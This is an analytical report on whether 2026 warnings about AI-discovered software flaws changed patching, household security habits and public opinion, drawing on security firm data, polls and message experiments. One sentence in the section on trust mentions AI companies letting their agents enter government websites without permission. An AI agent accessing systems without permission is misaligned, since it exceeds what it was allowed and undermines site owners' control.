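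Attackers are much faster. The security company Rapid7 followed 43 serious flaws that attackers began using between July and September 2026. On average, attackers started three days after the flaw became public, and 71% of the exploitation that Rapid7 tracked began within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). An organisation that takes 87 days to patch a flaw is therefore likely to remain exposed for weeks after attacks begin. Rapid7 counted the first known use of each flaw, so its figures do not show how quickly attackers reach any particular unpatched system. AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked, and one of its executives said that a surge in AI-driven exploitation "hasn't materialized".

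A second set of figures, this one from after April, comes from the security company Detectify's scans of 1,293 of its customers, reported in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026). Of the serious flaws still open on these customers' internet-facing systems, 86% in the United States, 92% in Britain and 97% in the Nordic countries were more than 90 days old. Zorz points out that a count of open flaws on one day does not measure how fast teams patch, so the figures do not show that most organisations ignored the warnings.

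Suppose a company discovers ten serious flaws a month, fixes nine within a week and never fixes the tenth because the affected machine is due for retirement. After three years it has 36 flaws it will never fix, 33 of them more than 90 days old, plus about two that it is currently fixing. A scan then would show that 87% of its open flaws were over 90 days old, even though it fixes nine out of ten within a week.

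Real organisations appear to be much slower than this imaginary one, judging by Detectify's other figures. Within 90 days of first detection, consumer goods companies fixed 46% of serious flaws, financial firms 31% and public bodies 8%. Detectify's chief executive blamed old equipment, slow procurement and systems that are hard to take offline. He also said that a security team may know exactly what to change in a system that another department owns. Frightening the security team does not give it the authority or money to fix these problems.

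Frightening directors might lead organisations to act. *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, an article in the trade publication CRN, reports that consultants saw a strong reaction to the April announcement (Alspach, 2026). An executive at the security firm Optiv said that "boardrooms are now listening", which helped clients argue for changes they already wanted. Jason Lewkowicz of Accenture recalled that at first about 80% of client conversations were about patching faster. He estimated that by October about 80% were about rethinking the whole approach, for example by working out which flaws attackers could reach.

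This is the best available account of alarm leading organisations without special access to act, and it suggests that the announcement worked by giving security staff permission and a budget. But the percentages are one consultant's impressions of what clients wanted to discuss. In the password experiments, intentions changed far more than behaviour, and the same could be true of companies. The people CRN interviewed also agreed that progress had been uneven.

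All four sources have a commercial interest in the subject, and none of them measured patching both before and after the April announcement.

| Source of the figures | Period covered | What the source sells | What the figures leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, in Poireault | Two years up to February 2026 | Credit ratings and risk research | Whether patching has become faster since April |
| Detectify, in Zorz | One day in 2026, plus fixing rates | Security scanning | What the same customers did before April |
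| Rapid7, in Pogorelec | July to September 2026 | Security products and monitoring | How fast defenders patched |
| Consultants, in Alspach | April to October 2026 | Security advice and services | What clients did after the conversations |

Figures from a company with a commercial interest can still be accurate. Rapid7's executive played down attacks by AI, although a more alarming message might have sold more of its products. A scanning company's customers are also unusual because they already pay to find flaws, and other organisations may well be slower.

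### An urgent patch and the price of hurrying

In October 2026 organisations received a much more specific warning than the one in April. Security researchers had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, with the help of OpenAI and Google models. PHP's developers released emergency patches on October 21, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The news had leaked early, and according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

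These organisations closed parts of their websites to the public within days, even though doing so was disruptive. They knew which software was at risk, could check whether they used it, and needed the closures only until they had installed a patch. In April, by contrast, Anthropic could not name the affected systems or say when they would be safe. The PHP case is consistent with the idea that people act when a danger is specific and fixable. It cannot prove this, because the threat was also more immediate, and famous websites that close are more likely to make the news than those that do nothing.

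By October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Some site owners may now feel they overreacted. As with Heartbleed, the only way to tell is to see what happens to unpatched sites, and five days is too short for that.

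Patching in a hurry can also break systems. Between November 11 and 17, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reported no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack. It did report that organisations were racing to fix flaws that AI had found, and that such haste can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to hurried patching, but that does not show that patching caused the others.

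The public still noticed the disruption. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) reports that 65% of people polled were worried about major cyberattacks on US computer systems. Managers who remember an outage after a rushed update may delay the next update. According to protection motivation theory, people weigh the drawbacks of a protective action when deciding whether to take it.

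Installing a patch before testing it makes sense when leaving the flaw open is the greater risk. Suppose, as a rough example, that an untested patch has a 1% chance of putting a hospital's systems out of action for a day. Installing it immediately causes an average of 0.01 days of downtime. Testing it for a week avoids that downtime but leaves the flaw open in the meantime.

- If attackers are already using the flaw, the hospital might have a 0.2% chance of a break-in that week, with 20 days of disruption. Waiting then costs 0.04 days, so the hospital should install the patch at once.
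- If nobody is using the flaw yet, the chance might be 0.02%. Waiting costs only 0.004 days, and the hospital should test first.

A hospital can judge whether a patch is urgent from a notice that attackers are using a particular flaw in a product it owns, but not from a statement that AI models have found thousands of flaws. General alarm may therefore lead organisations to rush every patch, including those that could safely have waited for testing.

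### What households were already doing

Households had no new tool or partner programme. The closest thing to a record of their precautions is a survey of 4,682 US adults by the non-profit Consumer Reports, reported in Aspen Digital's *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026). In the survey, 69% said they inspected links before clicking, 60% said they used two-step login and 48% said they had turned on automatic updates.

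These results appeared in October, but they mostly describe people who had not yet heard of Mythos, so they serve as a baseline. The interviews ran from March 13 to April 10, according to the full version, Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), and only the last four of those 29 days fell on or after the day of the announcement. About half of adults did not report switching on automatic updates, the step that Carlini and colleagues recommended to software users in April. Some of them may not have known that their devices update automatically.

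The report also gives one reason to expect little change. Only 16% of people thought individual consumers were mainly responsible for stopping digital scams, while 29% named the owners of online platforms and 18% the federal government. Scams are a different problem from software flaws, but people who expect platforms to deal with scams may also expect software companies to deal with flaws.

Consumer Reports surveyed another 2,082 adults between May 7 and 18, a month after the announcement. It did not ask them about passwords, two-step login or updates, so the May surveys of 2025 and 2026 cannot show whether these habits changed. Comparing the 60% for two-step login with older figures would also be misleading. Aspen Digital (2024) reported that 80% of adults used it for at least one account, but a fall of 20 percentage points in two years is unlikely, and the question was probably asked differently.

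Existing trends also make it harder to measure the effect of the announcements. Consumer Reports' *New Report* (2025) found that use of password managers, tracker-blocking browser extensions and file encryption had all increased since the previous year. If a survey now found that more people used password managers, some of the increase would probably have happened without any announcement about AI.

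The May 2026 survey did repeat one behavioural question, about which encrypted messaging apps people used. The share using none of the apps listed was 14% in April 2025 and 13% in May 2026, while use of Signal, an app known for its privacy, rose from 4% to 6%. We can learn little from changes this small, and encrypting messages does not protect a phone with an unpatched flaw.

Confidence in data privacy did fall. In Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2026), 29% of respondents in May 2026 were "not confident at all" that personal data such as their health history and financial information was private. That share had stayed between 13% and 16% from 2022 to 2025.

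This jump is far too large to be chance, and its timing fits the AI announcements, but they may not have caused it. The two most recent surveys were a year apart, and the question was about data that spreads without people's knowledge, which includes data that companies sell legally. The order of the questions may also have mattered. Consumer Reports always put this question in the last part of the survey, after a section that told people that many companies sell sensitive information about their customers. If the 2025 survey had no such section, the reminder could explain part of the fall in confidence.

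Even if the announcements caused some of the loss of confidence, this survey cannot show whether that loss leads people to take more precautions or to give up on them.

### Incidents are not precautions

Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked US adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026. Edelman reports in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* that the share who had experienced one did not detectably increase. This is evidence against the most alarming predictions, at least for the first summer, but it doesn't show whether people had protected themselves.

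The number of incidents depends on both attacks and defences. If attackers made 25% more attempts and better precautions stopped 20% of those that would otherwise have succeeded, the number of incidents would not change, because 1.25 × 0.80 = 1. It would also stay the same if neither attackers nor householders had changed their behaviour. The first poll took place two months after the Mythos announcement, so it cannot serve as a baseline for the announcement's effect.

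### The records that would settle the question

No published dataset shows whether households became more likely to install updates, switch on two-step login or change weak passwords because of an AI company's announcement, or whether organisations without access to Mythos patched faster after April than before. No published dataset links what a person or organisation heard to what they then did, so even a clear change in behaviour could have come from an employer's new rule, a real attack or a prompt on a phone.

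Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. Bitsight, which supplied the February data to Moody's, could repeat its analysis for flaws disclosed since April. It would have to compare the share patched within a fixed period, such as 30 days, because the slowest organisations have not yet had time to patch recent flaws. It would also have to compare flaws of similar severity in similar products, since AI has changed the mix of flaws.

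Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies that make phones, browsers and email services have the best records of what households did. They can see how many devices run the latest version of their software and how many accounts turn on two-step login each day. A rise in either figure after April 7 among people who had received no new prompt would be good evidence that the news had led them to act, especially if the rise was smaller in countries where the announcement got little coverage. If neither figure rose, only a survey could show whether people felt fatalistic or had not seen the news.

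## What polls and message experiments show about fear, fatalism and trust in AI companies

Nobody has published records of what households did after the April announcement, but pollsters have often asked Americans how they feel about AI. Fear of AI and distrust of the companies building it were both widespread before April 2026. When pollsters repeated a question a few months later, overall pessimism had hardly changed. Most pollsters did not ask what people thought could be done about the danger, so the polls measure alarm much better than fatalism.

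### Opinion before the April announcement

In the largest survey, Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between November 1 and December 11, 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic is itself an AI company, but it had no obvious reason to want this result, so its sponsorship is little reason to doubt it.

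Many people already expected AI-enabled attacks too. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (October 2025) reported a Gallup poll in which nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, and about 43% thought it very likely.

Two polls took place just before the Mythos announcement. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports telephone interviews with 1,397 adults between March 19 and 23. In these interviews, 38% said they were very concerned about AI and 42% said they were somewhat concerned. Among people who felt they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything.

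YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens between March 31 and April 2 and let them choose any number of words to describe their feelings about advances in AI. While 54% chose "cautious" and 47% chose "concerned", only 23% chose "scared". Someone can be "somewhat concerned" about AI without being afraid of it, for example because they dislike its effect on their children's homework. Quinnipiac's 80% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people felt fear, the emotion that Witte's theory is about.

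### The same questions after April

The most useful poll for detecting a change is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. It surveyed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20, and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19. Because 1,241 people took part both times, most of the difference between the two surveys comes from people changing their answers rather than from a change in the sample.

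The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years went from 41.9% to 39.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so public pessimism about AI in general is unlikely to have risen much in the months around the Mythos announcement. The share who had heard a lot or a great deal about AI did not rise either. But the survey ended before OpenAI's warnings in August and September, and it did not ask about hacking in both rounds.

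Three other pollsters have repeated their questions over different periods:

- Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of an annual series with Bentley University, reports a rise in the share who think AI does more harm than good. The figure was 40% in 2023, so the rise brought it back to roughly where it had been.
- Reuters and Ipsos have asked since March 2026 whether AI is having a negative impact on society. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) describes their September result as the highest so far.
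- YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 with recent ones.

Quinnipiac University also returned to the subject in September with *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has the same title as the March release. The table includes only questions that a pollster repeated.

| Pollster | Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
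| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI will have a negative impact on the country | 41.9% (February–March 2026) | 39.5% (June–July 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Opposes new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% |
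| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in International Business Times | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| YouGov | Concerned about AI ending humanity | Liberals 42%, conservatives 45% (2023) | Liberals 61%, conservatives 44% (2026) |

Comparing answers to different questions can make opinion appear to change when it hasn't. Quinnipiac found 80% of people concerned in March and 73% in September, but the March question was about AI in general and the September one was about whether future AI could threaten human survival. Gallup's 39% and Quinnipiac's 53% are also compatible, because Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose, while Quinnipiac reported only those who said more harm, those who said more good and those with no opinion.

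### Why one announcement cannot explain a change

Quinnipiac's figures give reason for caution about attributing growing pessimism to the announcements. The share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, before Anthropic had announced Mythos, and then stayed about the same. Someone who saw only the April 2025 and September 2026 results, 44% and 53%, could easily attribute the rise to a summer of alarming news. Gallup asks its question once a year, so its eight-point rise could also have come before the announcements.

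Opposition to local data centres rose by about 12 points in the Annenberg surveys and was the only opinion that clearly changed. The rise probably had little to do with dangerous capabilities. When Quinnipiac asked opponents of a local data centre for their reasons in March, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise, although the poll offered only those three options.

By September, many things could have influenced people's answers to polls about AI. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives", days before Politico published a poll on AI and human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called on AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. A poll taken that week measured reactions to these events together with worries about jobs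 and reactions to months of earlier news.

Concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives, although both groups could hear the same warnings. In a poll by The Economist and YouGov from September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Liberals may have paid more attention to the warnings, or may have come to associate AI with a government and a group of executives they dislike.

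Some small changes between polls are due to chance. A pollster needs about 2,000 people in each poll to be reasonably sure that a rise from 36% to 39% is more than chance, and more if the answers need heavy weighting. The underlying problem is that there is no unexposed group for comparison, because everybody in the country could have heard the announcements.

### Worried for society more than for oneself

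The polls suggest that the weakest part of many people's concern about AI is susceptibility, the sense that they are at risk themselves. In YouGov's survey just before the announcement, 46% expected AI to have negative effects on society, but only 28% expected them in their own lives. Similarly, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, while 19% thought it would affect them a lot.

Quinnipiac found a similar gap over jobs. In March, 70% of adults thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, while 30% of employed people were concerned that it could make their own job obsolete. Some of the workers who weren't concerned may be right that their jobs are safe. But someone who reasons the same way about hacking will agree that AI is dangerous and see no need to change their security settings.

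Hacking seems to feel more personal than AI in general. Ipsos (2026) found that 76% of people across 30 countries worried about being hacked for fraud or espionage. In the Annenberg survey of June and July, 69% expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security, the worst result for any of the 13 areas covered in its two rounds. Updates and two-step login address these fears. Annenberg didn't ask about privacy in its first round, in February, so the share might have been just as high then.

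None of these pollsters asked whether people had taken a precaution because of something they had heard about AI. The closest question was Annenberg's about how often people used AI, though giving up chatbots does not protect anyone from an attacker who uses AI to break into their phone. The share who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16% between the two rounds, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Some people may have been avoiding AI because it worried them, but the second round also took place during the summer holidays, when students and office workers have less use for it.

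### Support for collective protection

Fear of AI also leads people to want others to protect them. A person who can't fix the power grid's software can reasonably respond to a warning about it by supporting rules for AI companies. Witte's theory was about individual precautions, but this response resembles danger control because it is directed at the threat. A survey that covered only updates and passwords would miss it.

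Support for these measures was high in September. Quinnipiac found that 86% of adults favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought safe and responsible development mattered more than keeping the country ahead in AI, while 23% thought the opposite.

There was less agreement about how far to slow down, and the figures depend on the choices people had:

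- Quinnipiac offered four options. Some 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.
- Reuters and Ipsos asked whether slowing AI development would be good or bad. It would be good according to 55%, and bad according to 13%.
- Politico found 48% in favour of an outright pause, including 58% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris and 44% of those who had voted for Donald Trump.
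- Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported a poll in which half of voters thought AI was moving too fast.

Fewer people choose to stop AI development when they can choose to slow it instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it. So many of the 48% who told Politico they wanted a pause would probably have accepted a slowdown.

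When YouGov asked Britons how to prevent outbreaks of rogue AI, 64% thought companies should be legally liable for damage their systems cause, and 61% wanted stricter government rules on testing. Only 24% favoured letting the industry regulate itself.

Public demand for AI regulation predates the announcements. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, 71% of Americans already wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, and 75% told YouGov in the days before the Mythos announcement that AI should be more regulated. The share who told Annenberg that the government had done too little rose by only 2.5 points, which could easily be chance. Support was already so high that it had limited room to grow. A warning could still have made existing supporters keener, for instance more willing to write to a legislator, but these questions would not detect that.

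Poll respondents also give up nothing by supporting a rule. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3. In the survey, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

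By these figures, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and named AI as a top issue. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Believing that AI will probably kill everyone therefore seems to make hardly any difference to how people rank it as a political issue. It is still too strong to say that these voters "don't care", since they may worry about AI but worry more about rent and medical bills. Jain suggests that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives, which fits the gap between people's fears for society and their fears for themselves.

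### What the polls can say about fatalism

None of these polls measured fatalism directly, which would require asking whether anything people do could change the outcome. The pollsters mostly asked how bad or how likely the outcome was.

Politico polled more than 2,000 adults in September, and 63% saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, the figure in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Landymore describes many of them as "quite fatalistic", citing the 17% who were "almost certain" that AI could wipe everyone out. But being almost certain that something *could* happen is different from thinking that it will, and someone who held either belief could still think prevention was possible and campaign for a ban.

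The best evidence against widespread fatalism comes from combining two results from Quinnipiac's September poll. In that poll, 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 14% opposed independent safety standards or had no opinion. Even if all 14% were among the concerned, 59% of adults would be both concerned and in favour of standards. So at least four in five of those concerned about human survival still supported the standards.

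Respondents who wanted standards may not have expected them to work. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults between May 13 and 15, and 67% thought that US government policy probably or certainly would not ensure the appropriate use of AI. This is closer to fatalism than anything in the Politico poll because it concerns the remedy rather than the threat. Many people seem to want rules but doubt that the government will produce good ones. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) similarly reports an October poll in which most voters wanted new regulations and thought the administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough.

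However, the CBS question also measures people's opinion of the current government. About 80% of Democrats gave the pessimistic answer, compared with 47% of Republicans. A Democrat who expects nothing from President Trump may still expect a good deal from the next president, so the pessimistic answer does not necessarily show fatalism.

In its report on the 30 countries, Ipsos describes the public as "far from resigned" to a volatile world, although 66% thought an AI-based defence system could become a threat to humanity. That remark was about attitudes to world affairs in general, and Ipsos did not report asking whether precautions against AI are pointless. It is therefore no better as evidence than Landymore's opposite remark.

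A pollster could measure fatalism about AI by asking people to estimate the chance of a disaster if governments imposed strict safety rules, and again if they imposed none. This applies the method described earlier for two-step login to society as a whole. Someone who answers 20% and 60% is frightened but hopeful that rules would help. Someone who answers 58% and 60% is close to fatalism, because they think rules would make almost no difference. The pollster would need a separate pair of questions about hacking of people's own accounts, since a person who expects little from government rules may still trust a password manager.

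### Whether warnings breed distrust

Trust in AI companies was already very low before Anthropic announced Mythos. In late 2025, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI. Critics of the announcements sometimes argue that repeated warnings make people stop trusting these companies, which would require trust to have fallen after the warnings. In September 2026, 24% told Quinnipiac that they had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 74% had little or none. The higher figure does not necessarily mean that trust rose, because the earlier question was about letting companies make decisions and the later one was about trusting their leaders.

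Gallup's question about whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly is the closest there is to a repeated measure of trust in AI companies. The share with at least some trust fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30. Both declines fit the claim that warnings reduce trust, but the question covers all businesses that use AI, including shops and banks with chatbots. Overall trust in 2026 was also still slightly higher than in 2023 and 2024, before the run of announcements.

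Anthropic plans to repeat its survey regularly. If it asks the same question of a similar number of people, it will be able to detect a change of less than one percentage point. But a fall in trust would not show that warnings caused it, since AI companies did many other things in 2026 that could have reduced trust in them, including letting their agents enter government websites without permission.

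Questions about who should make decisions, like Anthropic's, also do not measure how many people disbelieve the companies' warnings. Politico asked about this more directly, and only 26% thought AI leaders were warning about the danger to humanity as a marketing stunt. If this result and Quinnipiac's 74% both describe the public in September, at least 48% of adults had little or no trust in AI leaders but did not call their warnings a stunt. That estimate combines two polls with different samples, and some of those people may have had no opinion about the warnings.

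Quinnipiac's poll alone allows a firmer calculation. It found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in AI leaders, who are both building the technology and warning about it, and that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. At least 47% must therefore have held both views.

The two attitudes may support each other. Someone who considers AI executives reckless will easily believe that they have built something dangerous. In the May CBS poll, 78% thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, but 71% thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% believed both. Suspicion of a company's motives, the subject of the persuasion knowledge model, evidently does not lead most people to dismiss everything the company does.

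Pollsters have mostly asked about trust in general, so their results don't distinguish people who think a company is greedy from people who think it made up its warning.

### Experiments with messages about AI

Experiments can show the effect of a message better than polls can, because researchers decide who sees it. The largest study on AI risk, *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. It ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, who read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits.

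The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more throughout. This is evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of human extinction would reduce their concern about ordinary crime. However, Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, and people still have limited time to act on it by improving their security.

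A 2026 study at Harvard found a larger change in a much less representative group. Among the audience of an event about AI, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Someone who moved by exactly that much would have raised their odds from 1 to 2.3, treating what they heard as fairly strong evidence. But the audience already had a median estimate of 50%, and, unlike a householder who glances at a headline, they had chosen to attend and heard a detailed argument. The study also had no control group, so the rise could partly reflect people giving the answer they thought the organisers wanted.

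In the Safety Nudges study of 45 AI users, 38 became more cautious and still found AI useful. Allowing for chance, the true share in a similar group could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. This suggests that caution need not turn into rejection or despair. However, being careful with a tool one has chosen to use is easier than protecting oneself against a stranger who is using it. The users could also see the benefits of AI for themselves, which many people who hear an announcement cannot.

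None of these experiments tested whether a warning is more credible from an AI company or from someone else. In Anthropic's survey, 43% trusted independent experts, which suggests that an outside scientist would be more credible, but that question was also about who should make decisions. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that attributed the same capability announcement to different sources and recorded what people believed and did.

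In an inexpensive experiment, researchers could show people the same warning about AI and software flaws, attributed at random to an AI company, a government agency or a university laboratory. With about 330 people reading each version, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 26% and 36% in the share who call the warning a marketing stunt. To separate doubts about competence from doubts about honesty, they could also reuse a question YouGov asked Britons in September about companies' ability to stop people using their models to steal confidential data (*How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2026). If the researchers then offered a link for switching on two-step login, they could count how many people in each group used it.

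## How AI companies could write announcements that lead to protection

Nobody has randomly assigned people to read different versions of an AI company's announcement and then recorded what they did. Advice on writing one therefore relies on experiments with other security messages, research in other fields and, for some choices, judgement alone. In the table below, "tested" means that researchers randomly assigned security messages and recorded behaviour. "Inferred" means that the support comes from surveys, records, theory or experiments on something other than security.

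| Choice | Recommendation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Name a specific step and explain how to take it | Tested: advice in a mock online shop doubled the share of people who logged out |
| Delivery | Write directly to affected organisations and list their affected systems | Tested: emails about Heartbleed led about one extra contact in eight to start patching |
| Audience | Start with software makers, and address households only when they can do something | Inferred from what firms with access to Mythos did |
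| Cost | Say how long the step takes | Inferred from surveys in which people rejected inconvenient advice |
| Deadline | Give a date | Untested |
| Speaker | Let the software's maker or a government agency ask people to act | Inferred from surveys about trust |
| Timing | Keep the details of a flaw private until there is a patch | Inferred from the attacks that followed the Heartbleed disclosure, and from a mathematical model |
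| Uncertainty | Give probabilities | Inferred from an experiment on salting icy roads |
| Commercial interest | Say what the company sells and whether readers need it | Untested |
| Outside checks | Let independent experts examine a random sample of the claims | Untested as a way to increase protective action |
| Follow-up | Promise a dated report on whether the warning came true | Untested |

Readers of an AI company's announcement often can't act as soon as they read it, unlike most people in both experiments behind the "tested" entries.

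### Two warnings from 2026

Anthropic's April announcement and the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (June 22, 2026) concern the same danger. They differ most in what they ask readers to do.

| Element | Anthropic, April | Five Eyes cyber security agencies, June |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | The technology industry, security researchers and governments | Boards and executives |
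| Severity | The fallout "could be severe" | Breaches can grow into "major operational and financial crises" |
| Susceptibility | Flaws in every major operating system and browser | "Breaches will occur" |
| When | "It will not be long" before such abilities spread | "The timeline is not years, it is months" |
| Evidence | Three patched flaws, test scores | None |
| Whether a remedy works | The same abilities help defenders find and fix flaws | Preparation helps contain a breach quickly |
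| Whether readers can manage it | Nothing for those without access | Success comes from "getting the basics right" |
| Named action | Open-source maintainers can apply for access | Five, including faster patching and tighter control over who can use critical systems |
| Cost of acting | The price of the model | Not stated |
| Deadline | None for readers; 90 days for Anthropic's own report | "Now" |

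In Witte's terms, both texts describe a serious threat, but the April text offers a remedy mainly to organisations that Anthropic had already chosen. The agencies did better by explaining what preparation achieves after warning that "Breaches will occur", which alone could make prevention seem pointless. They also told executives to give security staff the authority and resources they often lack.

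Even so, an executive could not easily tell when they had done what the agencies asked, because "Address legacy systems" has no end point. A more useful version would be "By September 30, list every machine whose maker no longer supplies patches, and disconnect from the internet any that you can't replace." The agencies could also have estimated how many days this would take an organisation of a given size.

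The April text gives stronger evidence than the agencies' text, which cited no model, test or incident. A reader who doubted Anthropic could not tell whether the agencies had checked its claims or just believed them. No records show which text led more people to act.

### Whom to address, and who should speak

AI companies should tell software makers first, because users can't install a patch until one exists. But many open-source maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 (12%), according to its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). On May 22, the dashboard listed 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched, as quoted in a post on Openwall's security mailing lists (Openwall, 2026).

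Recent reports don't fully explain the low share. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, they would cover only 39% of those flaws more than five months later. Anthropic has withdrawn some reports, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without telling the company, but a large backlog probably remains.

A more alarming announcement would not clear that backlog. Maintainers need accurate reports, draft patches and paid help. Anthropic's $4 million in donations to open-source security comes to less than $800 for each flaw it has reported. Carlini and colleagues said that AI models can already write first drafts of patches. A reader of *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) passed on another blogger's question about why Anthropic's reports didn't include patches.

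Among organisations that only run software, those most at risk may be the least likely to read a technical post. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners, 42 of whom answered questions about cyber security. One wrote that the highest-risk targets were "under-resourced operators of essential services", such as water, rural power and municipal systems. An AI company could reach these operators through their software suppliers and trade bodies.

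These organisations can prepare before a patch is available. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told organisations to expect a surge of updates, according to ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*. The Cloud Security Alliance, in *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"*, recommends rehearsing for several serious incidents at once. A hospital could do both by reserving staff time and practising with an ordinary patch.

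Households should hear from an AI company only when they have something to do. If the company must mention them earlier, it could tell them to leave automatic updates on and say that it knows of nothing else they need to do yet. This message might reassure people too much, and nobody has tested it.

The AI company should be the one to explain what its model can do, but it often doesn't know which versions of a product are safe. The software's maker does, and can prompt people on the screen where they install the update. Government agencies can warn organisations that follow neither company. Two days after the Five Eyes statement, for example, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) repeated the call to organisations across Canada.

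### When to publish

A company can announce what its model can do and publish the details of individual flaws on different dates. The details are more useful to attackers than the announcement. Carlini and colleagues reported that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched in April. Publishing the details then would have helped attackers exploit those flaws before people could defend themselves.

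Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, modelled a related decision, when to release the AI model itself, as a game between an AI company, a defender and an attacker. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an attack, or work backwards from the released patch. In each round, a successful attack causes this much damage:

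*Damage = full damage × (1 − share of users who have installed the patch)*

The share of users who have installed the patch starts at zero on release and grows at a fixed rate. Suppose an attack would cost $10 million a week if nobody had the patch. If 10% of all users install it each week, an attack three weeks after release costs $7 million that week. If 50% install it each week, everyone has it after two weeks, so the same attack costs nothing.

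In a game between attackers and defenders, Landolt and colleagues found that giving defenders the model first was better than releasing it to everyone or withholding it from everyone. The outcome depended on how far the defender's tools were ahead of the attacker's, and giving both sides the same model gave neither a head start. The result also depends on their assumptions, including estimates of AI capabilities from a panel of language models. It supports working with software makers before release, but can't show how companies should tell the public about a model's capabilities, because the game contains no public announcement.

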